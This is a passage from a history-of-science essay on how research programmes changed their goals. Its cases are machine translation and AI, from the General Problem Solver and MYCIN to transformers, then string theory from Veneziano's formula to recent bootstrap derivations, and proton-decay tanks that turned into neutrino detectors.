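The next advance came from a speech recognition group at IBM. Its members did not try to describe French or English grammar. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, went back to Weaver's suggestion of 1949 that statistics and information theory might solve the problem. Given a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e that maximises

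P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e, which can be estimated from large amounts of English text. The second is the probability that f would be the French version of e, which the group estimated from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Nobody told the computer which words matched. If "la maison" is paired with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", then "la" and "the" appear together in both pairs, which leaves "maison" to match "house". The procedure starts by treating all word pairings as equally likely, then repeatedly re-estimates their probabilities over thousands of sentences. On 73 new sentences, the first system gave an acceptable translation about half the time.

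*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) reproduces a contemptuous conference review, dated March 1988, of an earlier version of this work. The referee wrote that people had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science."

This kind of counting did little to answer Bar-Hillel's objection. The English half of such a system scored runs of two or three words, but in the story of Little John, "toy box" is two sentences away from "pen". In 2005 Kay raised the same objection to statistical methods, using a conversation he had overheard on a French train. A passenger asked whether the train went to Perpignan, and someone answered, "No, it stops in Béziers." The German verb for "stops" depends on whether the train ends its journey there or continues down another branch, so Kay concluded that a translator has to know the railway lines.

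Neural networks closed much of this gap. In a neural translation system, each word becomes a list of numbers, and training adjusts millions of weights so that the network gives a higher probability to translations people wrote. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called *attention*. Before producing each word, the network calculates how relevant every source word is and takes an average weighted by relevance, so a distant word can matter as much as a neighbouring one. Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural one in 2016, and in 2017 a group there designed the *transformer*, a network built almost entirely from attention, and tested it mainly on translation into German and French.

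Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that their system matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. The judges preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents than single sentences. Fluent output had made the remaining errors hard to spot, a problem Bar-Hillel had worried about with the 95 percent approach.

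Present-day language models, transformers trained on enormous amounts of text, easily interpret "The box was in the pen." They learned the relevant facts about toys and playpens from that text, so nobody had to compile the encyclopedia. The founding goal of machine translation has therefore largely been met for widely written languages, more than sixty years later than Dostert forecast.

### From general programs to specialists

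General AI went through much the same sequence. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a ten-person study at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

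Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the most ambitious early attempt, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957. It worked by *means-ends analysis*:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is not yet possible, make its missing condition a new goal and start again.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated how the General Problem Solver (GPS) works with the example of a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference between his situation and his goal is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so now he needs to reach the shop. Newell and Simon also meant GPS as a theory of human thought, and they checked its steps against recordings of students who talked aloud while working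 on logic problems.

George Ernst and Newell reported in 1969 that a later version of the General Problem Solver had handled eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and simple integrals. The program was general, but for each kind of problem a person had to supply the possible actions, the differences to look for and a table connecting them, and much of the intelligence went into this preparation. The method also did little to limit the number of sequences to search. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, so a program without a good guide to which differences matter would have too many to search long before it reached a problem of practical size.

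In Britain the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or guiding machines. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge", was supposed to connect the other two and consisted largely of building robots and general problem-solving programs. Lighthill thought well of A and C but found B disappointing, which he blamed on the *combinatorial explosion*, the growth in possibilities just described. He expected A and C to separate, with each closer to its neighbouring sciences than to the other.

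So Lighthill, like ALPAC, recommended keeping a practical activity and a scientific one while giving up the work meant to connect them. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had overlooked a fourth possibility, studying intelligence in its own right, independent of both brains and applications. That seems to describe McCarthy's own work accurately, but the objection did little to protect British funding, which continued at only a few universities.

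American researchers had meanwhile drawn their own lesson from GPS. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford argued that a program's power came mostly from the knowledge it contained and much less from its method of reasoning. This led to *expert systems*, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to one narrow kind of problem. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on serious infections. It had several hundred rules, such as "if an organism stains Gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus." To answer a question, MYCIN looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to it, then tried to establish those rules' conditions from further rules. Where it could not, it prompted the doctor for the information. MYCIN combined two pieces of supporting evidence with strengths x and y into a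 strength of x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the treatments recommended by MYCIN and a group of doctors, without knowing who had recommended each one. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford faculty members in the group. The test was small and the program never entered routine use, but no general problem solver had matched specialists on a comparable task.

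However, MYCIN had no knowledge beyond its rules. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that for cholera in the gut it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would die of dehydration long before the treatment ended. As in Bar-Hillel's toy box example, the program lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, in this case because every doctor takes it for granted. That year Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, in effect building Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia. Its staff entered millions of statements over the following decades without producing the general intelligence that Lenat had hoped for.

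### Nilsson's reminder

Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked on Shakey, an early robot that planned its own actions, thought the field had lost sight of its main goal. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) recalls that this goal had been to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Researchers had since made a major shift towards what he called *performance programs*, which were highly specialised and competent only in particular areas of expertise. The step from GPS to MYCIN is an example. When Doyle surveyed AI in 1996, he divided it into at least ten areas, and only cognitive modelling aimed mainly to reproduce features of human cognition.

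Researchers moved from general programs to specialised ones because a specialised program could perform comparably to experts within a few years, and sponsors could see that it did. From work on a general program, designers mostly learned how much knowledge it lacked. Feigenbaum openly defended the change, citing what earlier programs had shown, so it began as refocusing. It became more like drift where researchers built one narrow system after another under the name of artificial intelligence and no longer asked how these systems would lead to general intelligence.

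Nilsson wanted to keep the specialised work. He claimed that AI was beginning another transition, which would reinvigorate efforts to build general, humanlike programs, and that these would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. The general programs arrived about a quarter of a century later, but expert systems had contributed little to their development.

### How the general aim came back

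That route was not new either. The Dartmouth proposal had listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its weights after each mistake. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot represent some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and many researchers thought the result discredited the whole approach.

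*Backpropagation*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, solved in principle the problem of training neural networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. In practice the networks also needed far more data and faster computers. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Researchers began to call this work *deep learning*, after the networks' many layers.

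Translation research then led to more general programs. OpenAI trained the transformer only to predict the next word of a text. In 2020 it reported that GPT-3, a model of this kind with 175 billion weights, could answer questions, do short sums and write simple programs when given a few examples in its instructions. GPT-3 could also translate, although more than 90% of its training text was English and OpenAI had not designed it as a translation system. Machine translation researchers, who had once left general AI to others, found that general models could translate as one of many tasks.

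As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models use search engines, calculators and proof checkers as they work, the kind of specialised tool use that Nilsson described. They also write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so even self-improving machines, the last item on the Dartmouth list, have begun to look realistic.

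### Building intelligence and understanding it

The founders at Dartmouth had expected to build an intelligent machine by first describing intelligence precisely. Building intelligence and understanding it were therefore parts of one goal, and nobody needed to say which had priority. The General Problem Solver (GPS), for example, was both a program and a theory of thinking. The builders of today's models specified the network's structure and the training procedure, but training produced billions of numbers that they cannot understand simply by reading them, so they have a working machine without a precise description of its intelligence.

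Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that researchers suspended the second half of the founding goal when they turned to deep learning, and he makes a similar criticism of alignment research. This could have happened without anyone deciding on it. While nobody could build a capable system, a better account of reasoning or grammar was also the most promising way to improve a program, so the two halves supported each other. Once more data and larger networks reliably improved results, researchers could make progress on the first half while ignoring the second, and those who stopped to understand each step fell behind.

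At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticized statistical work on language. Peter Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* quotes him on its idea of success: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered that accurate statistical models are part of how science progresses, and that language may be too irregular for the small, elegant theories Chomsky preferred. Kay, himself a computational linguist, had made a related complaint when statistical papers already filled the field's meetings, arguing that ALPAC was still right and that good engineering requires good science.

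That was wrong as a forecast about translation. Engineers achieved good translation without a good theory of language, using the method that the 1988 referee had called unscientific. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Kenneth Church, who had worked on the statistical side himself, described a field that swung between empiricism and rationalism every couple of decades, and asked whether the 2010s would bring rationalism back. Instead, neural networks moved the field further toward empiricism during that decade.

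But Chomsky's and Kay's main point was about explanation, and better translations don't answer it. A model that correctly interprets "pen" as a playpen in the Little John story might represent the sizes of objects, or it might rely only on associations between words. One correct answer doesn't show which. Researchers investigate this by changing the sizes in the story to see whether the answer changes, and by looking inside the network. This is why "suspended" seems a fairer word than "abandoned" for the scientific half of the goal. Researchers now have working systems to study, which GPS's designers never had, although for most of the last decade far more people have worked on making the systems larger than on finding out how they work.

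## String theory, 1968 to the present

Physicists developed string theory to describe the particles that interact through the strong nuclear force. In 1974 two of them proposed using it as a theory of gravity instead, and soon afterwards as a theory of all the forces. Today many people who call themselves string theorists work on problems that involve no strings. This later change is much harder to date than the 1974 one, which was public from the start, and physicists still argue about whether it amounts to a failure.

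### A formula for the strong force

In the early 1960s physicists had a successful quantum theory of electromagnetism but none of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Accelerators kept producing new *hadrons*, the particles that feel this force, and none looked more basic than the rest. Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley concluded that it made no sense to single out a few as fundamental. He wanted to work out the *S-matrix*, which gives the probability of every possible outcome of a collision, from general principles such as the rule that probabilities add up to one. He called the idea a *bootstrap* because the hadrons would supply the forces that bind hadrons together.

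John Schwarz, one of Chew's students, recalls the main experimental clue in *The Early Years of String Theory* (2007). When physicists plotted the spins of hadrons against the squares of their masses, the points fell on nearly straight lines with a common slope. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano, a young Italian physicist, found a formula with this pattern built in. The *amplitude* of a collision is a number whose squared size gives the probability, and Veneziano built it from terms of the form

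A(s, t) = Γ(−α(s)) Γ(−α(t)) / Γ(−α(s) − α(t)).

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures how much momentum the particles exchange, and α(s) = α(0) + α′s is the straight line. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to other numbers and becomes infinite at 0, −1, −2 and so on. The amplitude therefore becomes infinite whenever α(s) reaches 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each infinity marks the mass of a particle that the collision can briefly form. Swapping s and t leaves the formula unchanged. Adding up the particles formed in the collision gives the same amplitude as adding up the particles exchanged. Chew's followers had been looking for this property, which they called *duality*.

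Veneziano meant his formula to describe one reaction, in which two pions turn into a pion and an omega meson. Other theorists extended it to any number of particles, and several noticed that it described vibrating strings. A spinning string under constant tension has a spin proportional to the square of its energy, which would explain the straight lines in plots of particles' spin against energy squared. The founding goal was clear enough, and Schwarz and Green recall in *The Early Years of String Theory at the Aspen Center for Physics* that several hundred theorists worked on it for about five years.

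In 1971 Claude Lovelace pointed out that the theory's probabilities would add up correctly only if spacetime had 26 dimensions. A second version, which Schwarz, André Neveu and Pierre Ramond developed that year, needed ten. Both versions contained a *tachyon*, a particle whose squared mass is negative, which usually means the theory is unstable. They also contained massless particles that matched no known hadron. Theorists spent several years trying to adjust the masses and the number of dimensions but never found a fully consistent way to do it.

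Some early string theorists were less interested in hadrons than their stated goal of describing them implied. *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024), a historical study, argues that their model-building drifted away from experiment before anyone proposed a new use for the models. Theorists valued the models because a few principles fixed almost every parameter, leaving little to adjust to fit the data.

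### From hadrons to gravity

The stall ended when physicists explained hadrons with a rival theory. Scattering experiments at Stanford in the late 1960s showed that hadrons contain smaller particles, called quarks, and a few years later physicists had a quantum field theory of how quarks interact. The theory also explained why hadrons behave like strings, since narrow trails of gluons, the particles that carry the force, bind the quarks together. By 1974 almost everyone had left string theory for what Schwarz calls greener pastures.

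Schwarz stayed, and so did Joël Scherk, a French physicist who spent the first half of 1974 with him at Caltech. They felt that such a compelling mathematical structure "ought to be good for something", as Schwarz puts it in *Reminiscences of Collaborations with Joël Scherk*. Merton noticed the same attachment to a method in officials, but here it led to a serious idea. One of the unwanted massless particles had two units of spin. Physicists expect both properties of the *graviton*, the hypothetical quantum of gravity. Scherk and Schwarz showed that at low energies the particle interacts as Einstein's general relativity requires.

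String theory also seemed to offer a way around an old problem with gravity. When physicists treat gravity as an exchange of point particles, their calculations give infinities at short distances, and removing them takes infinitely many new parameters. A string is spread out, which smooths the short-distance behavior that causes the infinities. To match the strength of gravity, the strings had to be almost twenty orders of magnitude smaller than hadrons, but the mathematics hardly changed.

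Scherk and Schwarz announced the new purpose at once in the title of their 1974 paper, "Dual Models for Non-Hadrons". In 1975, their essay summarising the argument received an honourable mention in a competition on gravity. Schwarz later said that they had "changed the goal of string theory". Tamiaki Yoneya, who had found the link to gravity independently in Japan, recalls in *Gravity from strings* (2009) how clear the two were about what they thought the theory described.

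The old goal had also kept theorists from removing the tachyon from the ten-dimensional theory. They knew by the early 1970s that they could do so by discarding half of the theory's states, but that half included the particle they wanted to identify as the pion. Once the theory no longer had to include a pion, Scherk, Ferdinando Gliozzi and David Olive discarded those states and found equal numbers of two kinds of particle, bosons and fermions, at every mass. This was strong evidence for *supersymmetry*, a symmetry that pairs each particle with a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. In this refocusing, theorists openly gave up the founding goal, and the change produced results within a few years.

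### 1984 and the hope for one answer

For another decade, few physicists worked on string theory. One reason for doubt was that the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right, and theories with this feature are prone to *anomalies*, in which a symmetry of the classical equations fails after quantum corrections. Some anomalies make a theory inconsistent. In 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green calculated the terms that could make string theory inconsistent and found that they cancelled, but only for two specific sets of forces. Consistency therefore seemed to determine which forces the theory could include.

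The result drew a large share of theoretical physicists into the subject. A Princeton group that included David Gross soon built a string theory with the more promising of the two sets. In 1985 other physicists showed how six of the nine dimensions of space could curl up into a shape called a *Calabi–Yau manifold*, too small to see. The shape's geometry determines which particles exist. For example, the number of certain kinds of holes fixes the number of particle families, of which experiments had found three.

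String theorists hoped for much more than a quantum theory of gravity. If only one shape for the extra dimensions was consistent, they could calculate the mass of the electron and the strengths of the forces instead of measuring them. In *The Strange Second Life of String Theory* (Quanta Magazine, 2016), Gross said that for a while in the mid-1980s he and his colleagues even thought the theory was unique.

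Doubts appeared as early as 1986, when Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists who had introduced the Calabi–Yau shapes, described a much larger class of solutions and remarked that the theory seemed to have lost its predictive power. In the 1990s theorists found that the five known versions of string theory were probably limits of a single underlying theory. But a single theory can have many solutions, and our universe would be only one of them.

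### Black holes and a tool for other problems

The theory's most admired result of that decade concerned black holes. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had concluded that a black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. Entropy normally measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside, and nobody knew what those arrangements were for a black hole.

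In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a black hole in string theory from *D-branes*, surfaces on which open strings can end. They counted the possible configurations in a version of the problem where gravity is too weak to form a black hole and the counting is manageable. Supersymmetry guarantees that the number stays the same as gravity gets stronger. The count gave the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, including the factor of one quarter.

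The calculation of black hole entropy was a success by Laudan's measure because it solved a problem that theorists already thought important. It was weaker as a test against observation. The calculation used a highly idealised black hole in five dimensions, and nobody has measured the entropy of a real black hole, so the result showed that two pieces of theory agree.

In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that a string theory with gravity in five dimensions is equivalent to a quantum field theory without gravity in four. The full string theory has five more dimensions, which are curled up. The five-dimensional space is curved very differently from our universe, so physicists didn't take it for a realistic model. The proposal was useful because when particles in the field theory interact so strongly that the usual methods fail, gravity in the string theory is weak, and physicists can often do the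 calculation there and translate the answer back.

Physicists used this *gauge–gravity correspondence* to apply string theory to the strong force again, this time as a way of calculating. They estimated how easily a very hot fluid of quarks and gluons flows. The calculation applied to a simpler, supersymmetric relative of the real theory, but the result was close to what collisions at Brookhaven National Laboratory suggested.

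Other uses followed in cosmology, the study of materials and pure mathematics. Mathematicians had been unable to work out how many spheres of a given kind fit inside a Calabi–Yau manifold. String theorists found a formula by considering how a string would move through the space, and mathematicians then proved it by their own methods. None of these uses depends on whether nature contains strings. This work resembles proof mining, except that Kreisel said plainly that he was asking a different question.

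### The landscape and the missing partners

In the early 2000s theorists found that string theory has far more than one solution. A curled-up shape can have hundreds of independent holes, and fields can thread each of them in a whole number of units. With 500 holes and ten allowed values for each, there are 10^500 combinations, each with its own particles and forces. That number is the usual estimate of how many solutions exist, and it is a lower bound. String theorists call the whole set of solutions the *landscape*.

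Eva Silverstein of Stanford University argues that a large landscape counts in the theory's favour because it could explain why our universe suits us. If universes of every kind exist, observers will find themselves in one of the few that can support them. The argument may be right, but accepting it means giving up the hope of 1984 that the constants of nature could be derived from first principles, since a constant that varies from one universe to another can't be derived that way.

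The "string wars" reached bookshops in 2006 with *Not Even Wrong* by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, and *The Trouble with Physics* by Lee Smolin. Woit took his title from Wolfgang Pauli's put-down for theories too vague to be wrong, and *String theory gets knotted* (2006), a review in Physics World, described a "rampant industry" covering even consciousness.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which began taking data a few years later, offered one possible test. Many physicists expected it to produce the supersymmetric partners of known particles. Experiments there found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no partners. In Gizmodo's *What Ever Happened to String Theory?*, a set of statements from November 2025, Woit calls this the final nail in the coffin. Carlo Rovelli, a founder of the rival theory of loop quantum gravity, lists supersymmetric particles with several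 other failed predictions, including miniature black holes in accelerators.

The result is weaker evidence than Woit suggests. String theory requires supersymmetry at some energy, but not necessarily one the LHC can reach. Physicists expected to find superpartners there mainly because of a separate argument about why the Higgs boson is so light. But string theorists had presented such particles as a possible sign that they were right, so they can hardly dismiss the failure to find them as irrelevant. Rovelli complains that string theorists can always adjust the theory to fit a negative result, which is also how Lakatos described a degenerating programme.

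### Deriving string theory from other assumptions

Since experiments cannot settle the matter soon, some physicists have gone back to Chew's method. They begin with principles that any theory of collisions should satisfy, and ask whether string theory is the only theory that satisfies them all. Clifford Cheung of Caltech told Wolchover for *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, a Quanta column of March 2026, that his group was asking which assumptions imply string theory, after decades in which people had studied its implications.

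Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, use two special assumptions in addition to standard ones such as relativity and the rule about probabilities. *Ultrasoftness* means that, as the energy rises with t held at a sufficiently negative value, the amplitude can fall faster than any chosen power of the energy. *Minimal zeros* is easiest to explain through the derivation:

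1. At very high energy the amplitude behaves like (−s)^α(t), where α(t) is now an unknown function.
2. An amplitude has a series of infinities, one for each particle mass, and each has a strength that depends on t. Where α(t) passes through certain negative whole numbers, the strengths of those at high mass must fall to zero.
3. An ultrasoft amplitude has an α(t) that keeps falling without limit, so it passes through infinitely many such numbers and there are infinitely many required zeros.
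4. The minimal-zeros assumption says that these are the only zeros, at every mass.
5. It follows that α(t) is a straight line and that the squared masses are evenly spaced. The only ultrasoft amplitude that fits is Veneziano's.

A similar argument leads to the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, the corresponding formula for closed strings, whose states include the graviton. Veneziano took the straight lines from experiment in 1968, but here they follow from the argument.

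Physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft, because strings stretch at high energies, whereas point particles would probe ever shorter distances. Woit calls using ultrasoftness to derive string theory "sophistry". The minimal-zeros assumption seems to me more doubtful, and Cheung and colleagues call it their least conservative condition. Amplitudes with extra zeros are also consistent. Excluding them amounts to asking for the simplest amplitude, which may not be the one that describes nature.

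Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, avoid assumptions about high energies in the first half of their argument. They study a theory of particles like gluons, without gravity, that has the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, labelled N = 4. Unknown physics at high energies would show up at low energies as a series of small corrections. Apart from a standard factor, the amplitude for four particles is

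−g²/(su) + a + b(s + u) + c(s² + u²) + d·su + …,

where g is the strength of the force and u, like t, measures exchanged momentum. Physicists normally assume that a, b, c and d can take any values, within broad limits.

Six-particle collisions restrict the coefficients a, c and d in the four-particle amplitude. A six-particle collision can happen as two four-particle collisions in a row, so its amplitude contains products like a². Supersymmetry relates the six-particle amplitudes to one another, and these relations hold only if g²c = (2/5)a² and g²d = a²/10, with similar equations for later terms. String theory satisfies these equations. For example, in suitable units it has a = g²π²/6 and c = g²π⁴/90, which satisfy the first equation because (2/5)(π²/6)² = π⁴/90.

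In the second half of their paper, Elvang and colleagues add standard conditions on high-energy behaviour and search numerically for which values are still allowed. The largest allowed value of c/a is 0.65802, compared with 0.65797 for strings. The allowed values converge on a single curve, and the position along it depends only on the string's tension.

This answers the charge of circularity better, because none of the inputs is specific to strings. Earlier bootstraps often assumed a relation, known from string theory, between amplitudes. Elvang and colleagues remark that it was perhaps unsurprising that those bootstraps produced strings, and they derive the relation instead of assuming it. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026), a proof published four months later, still relies on "a small amount of additional stringy input".

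However, much of the result depends on a technical condition. Elvang and colleagues require that the amplitude for six spinless particles contain no terms that change sign under mirror reflection. Without this parity condition, the equations for c and d disappear. The condition also excludes a known, consistent theory without strings, a version of the same supersymmetric field theory in which some particles are heavy. The calculation is only a first approximation, known as *tree level*, and it assumes the maximum amount of supersymmetry, though nobody has observed any supersymmetry in nature.

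In October 2026 Huang, Wan and colleagues, in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, proved the equations for every term in the series. They also proved that Veneziano's amplitude is the only solution under stated assumptions about high energies. The argument is weaker for gravity, the force that made string theory interesting in 1974, because the same reasoning allows a rival amplitude with infinitely many spins at a single mass unless they add a further assumption.

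Woit told Wolchover that Elvang's result was "not really surprising", since physicists have long known that some field theories can be described in terms of strings. Wolchover found this too dismissive. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a different approach to quantum gravity at Heidelberg, made the more basic objection that all these papers describe particles colliding in flat space, while at the shortest distances space may fluctuate so violently that such collisions have no meaning. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replied that any complete theory should still predict what happens in flat space. His reply is reasonable but leaves open whether the amplitudes of the right theory would satisfy the bootstrappers' assumptions at the high energies that correspond to those distances.

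### What became of unification

Woit argues that unification failed and string theorists moved on without changing their name. He told IAI TV that "string theory" now covers whatever this group is doing, none of which involves strings. He grants that the work has produced interesting mathematics. His main criticism is that for forty years the theory became more complicated and less predictive as people learned more about it.

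String theorists confirm part of this description. At the field's main annual conference in 2015, Silverstein was amused to be one of the few speakers to talk about "string theory proper". David Simmons-Duffin, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was studying water at the critical point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. He called himself a string theorist mostly because the term had become so broad.

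Defenders of string theory draw different conclusions. Thomas Van Riet of Leuven University accepts that the landscape rules out unique predictions and says that people who wrote grant applications twenty years ago promised too much. But he thinks mathematical consistency is so hard to achieve in quantum gravity that passing such tests, as in the black-hole calculation, is real evidence. Hiroshi Ooguri of Caltech calls string theory the only promising candidate for unification. He extrapolated from the history of particle physics to estimate, half in jest, that a realistic model might take 1,250 years. His estimate is a clear example of what Feyerabend complained about when he criticized defenders who ask to wait a little longer.

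The philosopher Richard Dawid gives the most careful version of the defence. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he argues that a theory can become probable without experiments if decades of searching turn up no alternative and the theory keeps giving unexpected results. How much the lack of alternatives matters depends on how hard people have searched. Woit believes that string theory's dominance kept alternatives from developing, and if he is right, their absence is weak evidence for the theory. Rovelli would also say that alternatives do exist.

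In 2019 Vafa and his colleagues proposed a string-based model in which dark energy and dark matter decrease over time. He says it now fits recent astronomical surveys better than any other model, and he expects a clearer picture within five to ten years. Confirmation would count against Woit's charge, but it would not favor string theory alone, because other theories also allow dark energy to change.

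The most direct statement that the goal had changed a second time came from Gross in 2016, who said that after a certain point in the early 1990s "people gave up on trying to connect to the real world". His recollection is too sweeping, since some theorists kept looking for realistic solutions throughout. It also seems at odds with Dawid's description of the 1990s as a time when string theorists presented their theory as a decisive breakthrough. If both accounts are roughly right, string theorists expressed the most confidence in public while many of them were moving to other problems.

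In the same 2016 article, Maldacena came closer to announcing a new goal when he redefined string theory as "Solid Theoretical Research in Natural Geometric Structures". The initials spell "strings", and the definition mentions neither gravity nor unification. Yet in 2025 Ooguri still described the ultimate goal as unifying general relativity with quantum mechanics and testing the result, and Schwarz said that much of the field believed it was on the right track to a unified theory.

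The move to tools began as something close to goal drift, because nobody seems to have decided on it and unification remained the public reason for the work. By 2016 many string theorists were defending the tools for their own sake, which is closer to refocusing. The physicist Sean Carroll, then at Caltech, had asked friends in the field why they were studying field theories in such detail. He found their answers logical, but several steps removed from describing the real universe.

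## Proton decay and fusion energy: physics programmes that changed their purpose

In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow of Harvard published a theory that unified the fundamental forces except gravity. No experiment within reach can settle whether string theory is right, but this less ambitious theory was much easier to test because it predicted that protons decay. Two groups, one of them in Japan, built large water tanks to watch for the decays and saw none. The Japanese group then rebuilt its tank to study neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with anything, and its successors found that neutrinos have mass.

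American fusion researchers also changed their stated purpose in the 1980s and 1990s, from generating electricity to understanding plasmas, which are gases so hot that electrons have come off their atoms. Their experiments were going reasonably well, but oil had become cheap.

### Why protons should decay

A proton consists of three quarks. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, has no ordinary reaction that turns quarks into lighter particles such as electrons, so the proton has nothing to decay into. In Georgi and Glashow's theory, known as SU(5) after its symmetry, the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are aspects of one force. Quarks in this theory belong to the same families as electrons and neutrinos, and the unified force can turn one member of a family into another.

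This form of proton decay, written p → e⁺π⁰, requires a very heavy particle, the X boson. Two of the proton's quarks briefly merge into an X, which becomes a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and an antiquark. The antiquark joins the remaining quark to form a neutral pion, a short-lived particle.

Theorists could estimate how long this should take. The strengths of the three forces change slowly with energy, and extrapolation suggested that they would become nearly equal at an energy corresponding to an X boson several hundred trillion times as heavy as a proton. The heavier the X, the rarer the decay. Roughly, the proton's lifetime is

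τ ≈ (M/m)⁴ / α² × ħ/(mc²),

where M and m are the masses of the X and the proton, α is the strength of the unified force, about 1/40, and ħ/(mc²) is about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. If M is 5 × 10¹⁴ times m, the lifetime comes to about 2 × 10³⁰ years. Detailed calculations ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10³² years, partly because the fourth power magnifies any error in M.

If the proton's lifetime is 2 × 10³⁰ years, any particular proton is very unlikely to decay even over the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. But a tonne of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁹ protons, so a few thousand tonnes should produce several hundred decays a year.

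### Two tanks and no decays

Water was cheap and could also serve as the detector. A charged particle that moves faster than light does in water gives off a cone of bluish light, called Cherenkov radiation, which light sensors on the walls record as a ring. In a proton decay, the positron makes one ring. The pion immediately turns into two photons, which make one or two more on the opposite side. The energies should add up to the proton's mass, and the momenta should nearly cancel because the proton was almost at rest.

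The IMB group, named after Irvine, Michigan and Brookhaven, built its tank in an Ohio salt mine. In 1983 it reported finding no such decays in 3,300 tonnes of water over 80 days, or about 2.4 × 10³² proton-years. If experimenters see no events, they can say with 90 percent confidence that the expected number was below 2.3. The group divided the proton-years by 2.3, allowed for decays the detector would have missed, and put the lifetime for this decay above 6.5 × 10³¹ years, beyond most of the predicted range.

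Masatoshi Koshiba of the University of Tokyo led the other group, in a mine at Kamioka in central Japan. His detector, Kamiokande, started running in July 1983. The last three letters of its name stood for "nucleon decay experiment". It held only about 3,000 tonnes of water, so Koshiba had a manufacturer develop light sensors half a metre across to get more information from each event. Kamiokande found no convincing evidence of decay either.

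The large sensors could also pick up particles with far less energy than a proton decay releases. Koshiba saw that, with some changes, the tank could detect neutrinos from the Sun. These neutrinos were already a puzzle because an experiment in South Dakota had been recording only about a third of the predicted number. The group removed radioactive radon from the water, added an outer layer to identify particles coming in from the rock, and installed better electronics.

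The rebuilt Kamiokande detector was running by early 1987. On 23 February it recorded eleven neutrinos within thirteen seconds from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy, and the IMB detector recorded eight. These detections confirmed that a collapsing star releases most of its energy as neutrinos. The group had decided to rebuild Kamiokande years earlier, so the supernova cannot explain its change of purpose, although it made the detector famous. In 1989 the group reported a little under half the predicted number of solar neutrinos, coming from the Sun's direction as expected.

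### The background becomes the discovery

Neutrinos also come from cosmic rays striking the atmosphere, and these neutrinos can imitate a proton decay. *Neutrino Masses and Oscillations* explains that both groups had gone deep underground to escape cosmic rays, but neutrinos pass easily through rock. The groups had to measure this background carefully to subtract it, and they found fewer muon neutrinos (one of the three known types) than expected. Nobody could be sure why, because the expected number depended on calculations about cosmic rays.

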